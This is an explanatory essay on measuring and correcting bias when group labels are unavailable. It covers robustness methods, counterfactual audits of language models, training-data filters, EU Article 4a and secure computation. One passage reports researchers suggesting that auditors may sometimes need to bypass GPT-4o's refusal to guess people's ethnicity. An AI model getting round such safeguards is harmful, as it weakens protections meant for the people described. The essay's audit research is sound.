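In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets without using group labels to train models or choose settings. Worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ordinary training and 60.1% for Just Train Twice. Methods that simply balanced the classes, for instance by showing the model as many blond people as non-blond people, averaged about 64%.

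They found that developers without group labels for validation can do well by choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class, such as waterbirds on any background. This requires only class labels, which developers always have. On six datasets, this rule came within 1.8 points of the best possible choice on average, while choosing by overall accuracy fell 15 points short. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the same rule where group labels don't exist.

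Researchers have since become more open about this dependence. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists Just Train Twice as "validation-group-supervised", separate from unsupervised methods. But the dependence remains, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that every method in its comparison used group information to choose the final model.

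Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used no group labels at any stage. Kumar trained an ordinary model to convergence, then blurred each training image and checked whether the prediction changed. The idea is that a model handles typical images with a general rule that survives blurring, but memorises exceptions by their fine details. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of images in the two rare groups and for 7% or fewer in the common ones. Kumar then retrained the model with equal weight on the changed and unchanged images of each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. This closes about four-fifths of the gap, but the result comes from a single training run on one dataset, with one strength of blur.

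### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and its last layer weighs those features to classify the image. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that the earlier layers often don't need repair. They trained a model on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. The model's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images but 94% on birds against plain grey. It had learned what the birds looked like but gave the background too much weight.

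Kirichenko and colleagues repair a model by keeping its earlier layers, discarding the last one and fitting a new one on a small set with equal numbers from every group. For Waterbirds, that set contains all 133 validation images of waterbirds on land and 133 images from each of the other three groups. They repeated this with ten random selections and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. These results were close to or better than group DRO's on all but MultiNLI. They argue that anyone who has group labels for validation should use them to train the model, not just to choose its settings. That seems right, given how much those labels were already contributing.

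LaBonte and colleagues tried the same repair with balanced classes instead of balanced groups. It reached 73.7% on CelebA, compared with 87.0% with group labels. They raised this to 83.9% by fitting the new layer to examples on which the finished model and an early version of it disagreed, though they still used some group labels to choose settings.

Retraining the last layer can't supply features the network never learned. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve results for the worst-performing group, but that models remained susceptible to misleading correlations.

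### When the hardest examples are mislabelled

A model's prediction can disagree with an example's label because the example is unusual or because the label is wrong. Just Train Twice repeats both kinds of example in its second round of training. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so mislabelling 2% of the training images at random would create more false examples of that group (about 70) than real ones.

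Group labels don't solve this by themselves. Suppose 30% of the bird labels are wrong at random. About 1,049 landbirds on land would then be labeled "waterbird", and only 39 of the real waterbirds on land would keep their correct label. If groups are formed from these recorded labels, 96% of the "waterbirds on land" will be landbirds, and worst-group training will push the model to misclassify them.

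*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies suggesting that wrong labels can badly damage many of these methods, whether or not they use group labels. The danger is greatest for methods that look for high losses or errors.

Their own method sets the weights by similarity instead of loss, giving more weight to training images that resemble images of the same class in a small reference set. The reference set has correct answers and group labels, and is made up mainly of the rare groups. A landbird labelled "waterbird" looks unlike the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight. In their tests, the method did substantially better than earlier methods when some labels were wrong, and no worse when the labels were clean. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence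 Functions* (2025) also uses a small, carefully labelled set to weight the rest of the data, and its method lost little accuracy when the researchers added wrong labels. The paper recommends spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of that small set.

Another approach is to correct the labels first, which *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) does by comparing each example with similar ones. Jo and colleagues found that this kind of correction works much less well when the wrong labels are concentrated in the rare groups, presumably because the similar examples are then mislabelled too. Real errors may well follow this pattern, for instance if doctors misdiagnose one group more often.

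### The worst-off cluster may not be the protected group

Hashimoto and colleagues called their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, partly because the minority it protects may not be one that has suffered discrimination. A model's losses might be highest for people with unusual jobs, or for a medical subtype like the untreated collapsed lungs described earlier. Reducing those losses may be worthwhile, but it does not show that a lender treats women fairly.

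Inferring the protected group first doesn't guarantee success either. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can treat inferred groups identically and still treat the true groups differently. For example, a lender might serve four streets of 100 people each, where group A makes up 100%, 60%, 40% and 0% of the residents. Assigning everyone to their street's majority puts the first two streets in group A and the other two in group B. If the lender approves everyone in the first and third streets and nobody else, both inferred groups have an approval rate of 50%, but the true rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B.

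The benchmarks may also be easier than many real cases, because most of them involve a misleading shortcut that training can correct. Yang and colleagues found that no method helped much when a group was rare but membership in it had no strong link to the answer. On one set of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy was 68.6% with ordinary training and 68.7% with the best of the other methods. A developer with that problem probably needs more data from the group, and has to know who belongs to the group to collect that data.

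## Language models: attributes that are never stated but can be inferred

Waterbirds comes with group labels that researchers can choose to hide, but chatbot developers usually have no such labels. Users may have to give an email address and a date of birth to open an account, but hardly ever their race, religion or disability. The web pages used to train a chatbot rarely come with any record of who wrote them.

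What people type can reveal sensitive attributes they never state. A cover letter has a name at the top, and names often indicate sex and race, which is why lenders' auditors use surnames to estimate race. Someone who writes "he be working" probably grew up around speakers of African American English. Someone who asks how to fast safely during Ramadan is probably Muslim. These clues are harder to remove than a column in a lender's table, because a chatbot needs the user's words to answer the question.

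Auditors have found a way to test for unequal treatment without any personal records, which is to make up the users.

### How a counterfactual test works

A counterfactual test changes only the signal of group membership in an input and checks whether the output changes. With names, it goes roughly like this:

1. Take a request, such as "Suggest five simple projects for ECE".
2. Send it to the model twice, once with a note that the user is called Laura and once with a note that he is called Peter.
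3. Send each version several more times. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two answers to Laura will differ as well.
4. Give the answers to a grader who doesn't know which name goes with which answer, and ask whether they differ in quality or in a way that fits a stereotype.
5. Repeat with many requests and many names, because a single name can also suggest a person's age or class.
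6. Subtract the differences that run against the stereotype from those that fit it.

Subtracting the pairs that run against the stereotype from those that fit it removes most of the effect of chance, which should produce both kinds about equally often. If 12 pairs in 1,000 fit the stereotype and 9 run against it, the net rate is 0.3%.

Detecting rare effects requires large tests. If one pair in 1,000 shows a harmful difference, an auditor needs to test about 3,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

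### Names in ChatGPT conversations

In 2024, OpenAI ran a test of this kind on millions of real requests. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* covers names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, 66 tasks and six models. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a language model read the chats for them, compare the answers and report any patterns. Human raters separately checked the grading model's judgements and largely agreed with them, though less closely on race than on gender.

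Answer quality did not depend on the user's name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas with older models. For example, a model might interpret "ECE" as electrical and computer engineering or as early childhood education depending on the user's name.

This study is good evidence that a name alone rarely makes ChatGPT's answers worse, but weaker evidence about the effects of other signals. OpenAI notes that not all users share their name and that other information probably matters too. The study was also mostly in English, and the grader was one of OpenAI's own models, which could overlook the same stereotypes that ChatGPT repeats.

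The test has since become routine. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, lists one bias evaluation, called "first-person fairness". This term refers to fairness towards the user, not towards people the model is asked to judge, such as job applicants.

### Dialect without any mention of race

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, varied the dialect of a text instead of a person's name. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standardized American English. They put each version into several differently worded sentences, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared how likely the model was to continue with "lazy", "intelligent" and other adjectives.

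The study covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to the 2023 version of GPT-4. When the question named African Americans, the adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the only cue was text written in African American English, the adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The models' hypothetical decisions also differed by dialect. When they judged a defendant from only a short text, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in Standardized American English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with Standardized American English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

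The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, and scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the question named African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect differed, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. A developer who tested only with the word "Black" would have concluded that the training had largely solved the problem.

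Hofmann and colleagues also considered whether a general bias against non-standard English could explain the results, and found that it could not adequately do so. The courtroom figures are weaker evidence of real harm, because no court would decide a case on one tweet. All 12 models are also now old.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) again uses matched tweets, but has models rate the writers on a scale, either one at a time or in pairs. The bias was stronger when the models rated writers in pairs. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get a more biased result than a test of individual ratings would predict.

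### Hiring tests: the gap has changed direction

Economists have long tested employers by sending them similar résumés under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies this method to 14 language models, from GPT-3.5 to the frontier models of mid-2026, using 24,024 pairs of résumés for each model. Only one model favoured White-coded names. Every significant gap among the others favoured Black-coded names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Models that favoured Black-coded names also tended to favour female-coded ones, so the two gaps may have a common cause, perhaps the training intended to prevent discrimination.

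These gaps are small, but because of the reversal, a correction designed for the older bias would make the newer one worse, and nobody would notice without testing again.

An average can also hide gaps between particular names. *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026) found little or no average bias between groups when models compared a résumé with a clear job description. Yet one model, Nemotron, gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names. When asked to make up names for people in various occupations, models rarely gave orthopaedic surgeons female names, and used surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes less often than others. So a model can have strong associations that barely affect its scores when it has specific criteria to apply.

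Simple tests can also miss bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that telling a model not to discriminate seemed to work in such tests. When the researchers added a company name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

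### Removing the signal inside the model

The same paper tries a repair that amounts to withholding race and gender inside the model. At each step of its calculations, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers used simple made-up examples to find the directions in these numbers that track race and gender. They then gave every candidate the same value along those directions:

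new activations = a − (a · u)u + cu

Here a is the original list, u is the direction (with length 1) and c is a neutral value. Suppose the résumé has a value of 3 along the gender direction under a woman's name and −1 under a man's. Setting c to 1 changes both values to 1 and leaves the rest of the information about the candidate unchanged.

This cut the gaps to typically under 1%, and always below 2.5%, while largely preserving the model's performance. It's a much more promising way to withhold an attribute than deleting the name from a résumé, because a women's college or a year of maternity leave might activate the same direction as the name. Finding the direction still requires group labels, but the labelled people can be fictional. In practice, a company that rents a commercial model over the internet normally can't change the model's activations.

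### Would a language model stop for everyone?

Some researchers want general-purpose language models to help drive cars because the models contain knowledge about the world that is hard to program. In the United States, human drivers are less likely to stop for Black pedestrians, and a model trained on human writing might learn to do the same. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests for this bias in the decision to stop, not in whether a camera-based detector sees the pedestrian.

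To test language models, the researchers turned street images into 3,157 written scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They removed any mention of demographics, then added one characteristic at a time and asked the models whether the car should stop.

| Model | How often it chose to stop |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92% with no gender given, 61% for women, 10% for paralysed people |
| Llama-3.1 | At least 99.6% for every disability label except "paralysed" (95%) |
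| Mistral | 98% for women, 97% for men, less with no gender given |
| GPT-4o | Nearly always, with a few differences of about half a point |

The 10% figure is alarming, but it may be partly due to a confusing scene. A description of a paralysed person stepping into the road seems contradictory unless it also mentions a wheelchair. That doesn't explain the 31-point gap for women. However, the Qwen-3 model used here is small, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the much larger GPT-4o showed almost no difference.

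The researchers needed another method for models that read images, because they couldn't photograph the same street twice with only the pedestrian's ethnicity changed. They first selected images that the model itself had labelled as showing a person who meant to cross and a car that had to stop. They then asked it whether to stop and, separately, what group the person belonged to. Qwen-2.5-VL's answer was to stop for 7% of the people it labelled "fair white" and for none of those it labelled dark-skinned.

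This is weaker evidence than the text test because the people in the two groups were on different streets and the model guessed the group labels. The model is also unfit to drive for reasons unrelated to skin tone, since it stopped for only 7% of the people it had just classified as needing the car to stop.

The image test could not be run on GPT-4o because the model refused to guess anyone's gender or ethnicity. That refusal is sensible in a chatbot, but here it blocked an audit. Yoldas and colleagues suggest that auditors may sometimes need to bypass such protections. Human annotators could instead label the images, as they did for the pedestrian detectors, and the protection could stay in place.

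On average, the models chose to stop more often when a scene gave no demographic information, which is a reason to withhold it. The model that described the images had mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked, and a filter between the description and the driving decision could remove such words. But Mistral stopped less often without demographic information, so a developer would have to test the filter with each model.

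### What invented users can replace

Counterfactual tests solve the problem that the British benefits department could not, because auditors specify race in the test instead of asking real people for their race. Auditors can also test groups too small to appear in most samples and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

However, the tests measure only how a signal changes the response to an otherwise identical request, and real groups also differ in what they ask. Suppose that, regardless of who asks, a chatbot is wrong about 20% of immigration questions and 5% of all others. If 30% of one group's questions concern immigration and 10% of another's do, the first group gets wrong answers 9.5% of the time and the second 6.5%. A counterfactual test would find no difference, because changing the name on a question doesn't change the answer.

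Realistic examples of how people write are also hard to invent. Translating a tweet into another dialect keeps the meaning and changes the grammar, but speakers of that dialect may also choose different subjects and jokes. Hofmann and colleagues therefore repeated their test with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect and got broadly consistent results. That version is more realistic, but it can't separate the effects of dialect and subject.

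Software can now generate the questions too, keeping and varying those that reveal the largest differences. This finds more biased answers than a fixed list would, but the results don't show how often real users get such answers, because the software searches for bad cases.

A developer could partly fill this gap by asking a few thousand volunteers to state their background and share their chats. The volunteers might not be typical users, but their chats would contain real questions.

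### A list of banned words

So far, the withheld information has been about users. Developers also withhold text from training, usually to stop a model from repeating abuse. For example, C4, a widely used collection of web pages, excludes every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection without this step to see what it had removed. The pages did not record their writers' race, so the researchers estimated each page's dialect with a model based on 60 million tweets and census data. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

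Much of the removed text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only about 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters concerned medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read some of the removed pages and judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual.

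After filtering, only 0.07% of the pages in C4 were in African American English, mainly because the dialect was already rare before the list was applied. The list deleted about 8% of all pages and 42% of those in the dialect, which implies that the dialect's share was about 0.11% beforehand. Restoring every deleted page would therefore leave it almost as rare. These estimates rely on a classifier built on tweets, which may well miss the dialect in longer writing.

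Dodge and colleagues measured what the list removed but didn't test how the removal affected a model. They expected models trained on the filtered text to do worse on text by and about minorities. Experiments on existing models support this expectation. Further training on non-toxic text made the models worse at predicting White-aligned English, but the decline was larger for African American English and for sentences that mention minorities.

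The problem extends beyond C4. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open collections of training text. African American Language was under-represented in all of them, and most automated filters were more likely to keep White Mainstream English.

### Filters that weaken toxicity detection

A filter can also remove examples of what a developer later wants a model to recognise. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. For some models, they filtered out every page that a program scored above a threshold for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strictest threshold, 0.3, removed 39% of the text.

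The models trained on the most heavily filtered text were the least likely to produce toxic text but the worst at identifying it, even though every model was trained further on labelled examples of toxic text before the test. The strictest filter also lowered scores on ordinary question-answering by an average of 2.7%.

The losses from filtering depended more on which text was removed than on how much. Longpre and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity scores, and those models were the best at detecting toxicity on every dataset. Removing low-quality pages improved both toxicity detection and most question-answering despite the loss of data, although it made the models' own output more toxic.

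The losses in detection could be small. In a related experiment, removing all books, another large source of toxic language, lowered the average detection score by 1.3%. The results suggest that a model with less exposure to abuse is somewhat worse at spotting it, but they don't show whether it misses more of the abuse aimed at one group than at another.

### Adding toxic text to make a model easier to correct

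Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the argument about repair directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of each model's data.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

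entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1, so if the entanglement is 0.8, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units along another concept, which the model may need. In a tiny test network, a concept that was rare in training was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced its entanglement.

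The researchers then tried several ways to make the language models less toxic. In steering, they found a direction for toxicity and pushed the activations away from it while the model wrote. In DPO, a common training method, they showed the model pairs of better and worse answers. Lower numbers are better throughout the table. The first two columns are toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts, and the last measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

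| 4chan text and correction | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, uncorrected | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10%, uncorrected | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| None, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10%, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| None, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10%, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| None, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10%, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

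The model trained with 10% toxic text was more toxic than the clean model before correction and less toxic after it. With weak steering or DPO, its toxicity fell more on both sets of prompts, with almost no extra damage to ordinary prediction. The advantage is less clear with stronger correction. Medium steering of this model and strong steering of the clean one did similar damage to ordinary prediction, and the clean model was then slightly less toxic on the second set of prompts.

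Raising the share of toxic text above about 10% made steering less effective, though it still worked better than with no toxic text. The paper also reports that attacks on the strongly steered models succeeded 38.5% of the time with toxic training text and 46% without it. With 200 attack prompts for each model, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Of the three studies, this one best supports the claim that withholding data can make a failure harder to fix, because Li and colleagues kept the clean text constant and changed only what they added. But they trained on each mixture only twice, using models far smaller than commercial ones, and they say that the right amount of toxic data has to be found by experiment. Toxicity is also not a sensitive attribute. Posts from 4chan contain plenty of abuse about minorities but are a poor sample of how minorities write, so adding them would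 not replace the pages that the banned-word list removed.

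## Using sensitive data only for testing: European law and secure computation

Auditors can test a chatbot with invented users, but an audit of a hiring or benefits system usually needs facts about real applicants. In the European Union, the GDPR restricts the use of many of those facts, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias.

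Since July 2026, a provision called Article 4a has allowed organisations to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. Cryptography can also let an auditor compare groups without showing anyone's answers to the organisation being tested.

### What the GDPR restricts

The GDPR forbids organisations to collect, store or use special category data unless an exception applies. According to *Article 4a*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the new provision, this includes data about ethnic origin, religion, politics, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometrics used to identify someone.

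Age and sex are not on the list, so a company can compare results for men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Disability is not listed by name, but the European Disability Forum (EDF) writes in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes* (2026) that information about it usually counts as health data. An ethnicity that a company guesses from a surname probably counts as sensitive data too, so the American lenders' method would not avoid the restriction.

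One exception is explicit consent, which people must give freely. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that job seekers may be unable to consent freely because employers have so much power over them. People who refuse consent are also missing from the data.

Another exception covers uses that EU or national law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. The AI Act originally gave such permission in Article 10(5), but only to providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop AI for purposes such as recruitment, lending and social benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026 and applies to many more organisations.

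### The six conditions

Providers of high-risk systems may use special category data only "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must follow the GDPR and also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
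3. Only authorised people can see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Strict necessity requires more than showing that the data would be useful. A provider that can find the bias with 1,000 records will struggle to justify using a million. One sensible way to meet the standard would be to calculate in advance how many people from each group the test needs.

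The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and to providers of systems and models that are not high-risk. The same six conditions apply, and the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in the preamble that deployers can cause bias too, and that systems that are not high-risk can still do serious harm. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits and could exclude some groups from a service.

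However, the paragraph ends by stating that it "does not create any obligation" to test. A company whose system is not high-risk can therefore choose not to look for bias, at least under Article 4a.

Even providers of high-risk systems do not have to test their systems for bias yet. The same regulation postponed their duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The permission to use sensitive data came first so that providers could start testing before those dates.

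### Skin-tone labels on street images

Suppose a European carmaker wants to know whether its pedestrian detector misses darker-skinned people more often. It has its own street images but no skin-tone labels.

Article 4a probably doesn't help the carmaker. The AI Act leaves most rules for high-risk AI in vehicles, aircraft and some other products to the laws for those industries, and Article 4a is not among the few provisions that still apply. The carmaker would need another exception under the GDPR, perhaps the one for scientific research.

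A company that develops a general-purpose detector might be able to use Article 4a. It would first have to show that computer-generated pedestrians were not good enough, which seems plausible because they may not reproduce the poor lighting and blur of real street images. It could label the real images and then blur the faces. If nobody could identify the people afterwards, the GDPR would no longer apply to the finished test set, but the company would still need a legal basis for the labelling.

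The ban on access by other parties is harder to satisfy. In the first American audit of skin tone, researchers sent cropped pictures to online workers, and another team later reused the labels. A company relying on Article 4a could not share labelled pictures of identifiable people like this. It might be able to hire annotators who work strictly on its instructions, but the wording doesn't make clear whether they would count as another party.

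Deleting the data also makes later versions harder to test. Each new version of a detector can introduce new errors, so engineers like to rerun a fixed test set. If the company has to delete its labels after correcting the first version, it will need to label more pictures to check the second. It could argue that it has not finished correcting the bias while the product is still changing, but a regulator might not accept an argument that lets it keep the data indefinitely.

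These restrictions don't apply to age labels, so the company could still compare results for children and adults.

### The origin of grant recipients

The Dutch student finance agency's fraud checks affected students with a non-European background much more than others, but the agency had no record of students' origins. Article 4a might not have covered the agency's scoring rule, because the AI Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Suppose instead the agency had used a machine-learning model.

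The agency would struggle to show that holding each student's origin was strictly necessary, because the national statistics office supplied group totals that were enough to measure the disparity. It could more easily reject postcode statistics as an alternative, because they had proved inconclusive.

Totals can show that a model flags one group too often, but many training methods for reducing the gap require data on which students belong to the group. The agency might therefore meet the first condition for correcting the bias but not for detecting it.

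The ban on sharing would also make it hard to give individual records to an outside auditor. This protects students, but it leaves the agency to examine its own system unless the auditor can work with totals or encrypted data.

Article 4a also doesn't supply data that nobody has collected. It doesn't require students to state their origin or a statistics office to help.

### How demographic data can harm the people an audit should protect

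Andrus and Villeneuve's *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) describes harms that more secure storage of demographic data would not always prevent, though they do not oppose all use of such data.

The most direct danger is that somebody uses the data to discriminate. Government agencies also increasingly request data from companies. In the United States, officials can use a person's country of birth, language and contacts to help infer that the person has no legal right to stay, which can lead to their detention and deportation.

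Organisations also find new uses for data they already have. In 2019 the US government developed a tool called PATTERN, trained partly on demographic data, to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and recommend suitable programmes. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although it was not designed for that purpose.

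People who expect misuse may stop sharing information, even when sharing would help them. Users of the dating app Grindr became much less likely to state their HIV status after learning that the company had shared this information with analytics firms. An audit that damages trust in this way can reduce the quality of the data available for later audits.

The categories can be wrong. Discrimination often depends on how strangers see someone's race, which may differ from how that person describes it, so an audit based only on people's own descriptions can miss discrimination. Broad categories also hide differences. The usual surname method puts Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in one group, although some communities within it are far more disadvantaged than others. Forms that offer only "male" and "female" misrepresent non-binary people, and being put in the wrong category can itself be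 distressing.

Andrus and Villeneuve also worry about who decides what counts as bias. A company that holds the data can choose the groups and the measure of fairness, then adjust its system until the results look good. It may also draw attention to a small disparity when the more important question is whether the system should exist. They propose giving the people described by the data a say in its use, for example through a cooperative that sets the terms for any audit. This addresses control better than encryption does, but such cooperatives are unlikely to form unless regulators press companies to work with them.

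### Objections to Article 4a

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, raises several of these concerns about the new law in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others. EDRi warns that Article 4a could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also considers pseudonymisation weak protection. Replacing a name with a code leaves details such as age, job and postcode, which together may identify someone, and EDRi cites research showing that advanced AI tools make such identification easier.

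EDRi also objects that the permission extends to systems that are not high-risk. Most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to these systems, so regulators will find it harder to check whether their developers misuse the data. I think this is EDRi's most serious objection, because conditions such as deleting the data offer little protection if nobody checks that developers meet them.

The EU's data protection authorities raised similar concerns before the law passed, in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). Pingen notes in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* that the extension to more organisations was a central concern. The authorities acknowledged that undetected bias carries risks, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. A summary on Mondaq reports that they wanted to allow the use of sensitive data only where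 it is strictly necessary and the risk from bias is serious enough. The final text requires strict necessity and names the kinds of harm that justify testing, but doesn't specify how serious the risk must be.

A separate proposal would change the GDPR. EDRi fears that it would allow more sensitive data to remain in AI training sets when the data is difficult to remove. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament before the proposal can become law.

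### The case for access

Disabled people have a strong interest in both privacy and testing. EDF says developers must find and correct AI bias, which can affect disabled people's access to work, education and benefits. But it criticises Article 4a, partly because organisations can use sensitive data without consent and will often decide for themselves whether they need it.

EDF is also concerned about who profits. To make speech recognition work for people with unusual speech, a company needs recordings of their voices, and to make software for sign language, it needs videos of faces and bodies. EDF argues that if companies can take this material for "bias correction" without permission or payment, the law risks "turning inclusion into extraction". It wants stronger duties on developers, and it cites a letter in which more than 80 organisations and experts, including children's rights organisations,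 asked lawmakers to exclude children's data from Article 4a.

Synthetic data are an alternative to real data, but EDF notes that they can reproduce the gaps and mistaken assumptions of the records they imitate. If a hiring dataset contains five wheelchair users, a program can generate 5,000 fictional ones, but they will all be based on those five.

Withholding the data also harms people, who are harder to see because nobody has counted them. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a common cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals expose a shocking result, and the company hastily changes the system. Less obvious discrimination can continue unnoticed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many American states and local authorities failed to record patients' race, which for a time obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

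These arguments support limited access with outside supervision more than they support a ban. A person who refuses to disclose their religion has a clear interest in keeping it private, but another member of that religion may want to know whether an employer's software rejects them unfairly. Both would be better off if an auditor could measure the disparity in rejections without anyone seeing individual answers.

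### How to add up answers that nobody can see

Secure multi-party computation lets two or more organisations calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. He and colleagues describe a simple version for hiring, with a company and an independent third party.

Each applicant's answer is a number, x. Here x is 1 for members of an ethnic group and 0 for everyone else. A program picks a random number, r, and splits the answer into two shares:

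company's share = x + r

third party's share = x − r

Adding the two shares cancels r and gives 2x, so half the sum is the original answer. Neither share is enough by itself to recover it.

| Applicant | True answer | Random number | Company's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 40 | 41 | −39 |
| Ben | 0 | −12 | −12 | 12 |
| Carla | 1 | 25 | 26 | −24 |
| Total | 2 | | 55 | −51 |

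The company and the third party exchange only their totals, 55 and −51. Half their sum is 2, so two applicants belong to the group. If the company interviewed Ana and Ben, each side can add up its shares for just those applicants. These totals are 29 and −27, and half their sum is 1, so the company interviewed one of the group's two members, a rate of 50%.

In this simple version, the third party has to know which applicants the company interviewed, although more elaborate methods can hide that too. Real systems also draw the random numbers from an enormous range, so a share reveals nothing about the answer.

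The method still requires some trust. In He and colleagues' version, the third party's service creates both shares, so it briefly handles the real answer. Splitting the answer on the applicant's phone would avoid this. If the company and the third party secretly combined their shares, they could recover every answer.

It is also unclear how the method fits Article 4a, which requires advanced privacy protection but forbids access by other parties. A third party that holds only meaningless shares arguably has no access to sensitive data. Without guidance from regulators, a cautious company might avoid one of the safest ways to run an audit.

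### Would people take part?

He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR and analysed 795 of the responses. Participants first learned how the method worked and had to pass a short test. They then chose between designs and rated individual features on a seven-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings to scores from 0 to 100.

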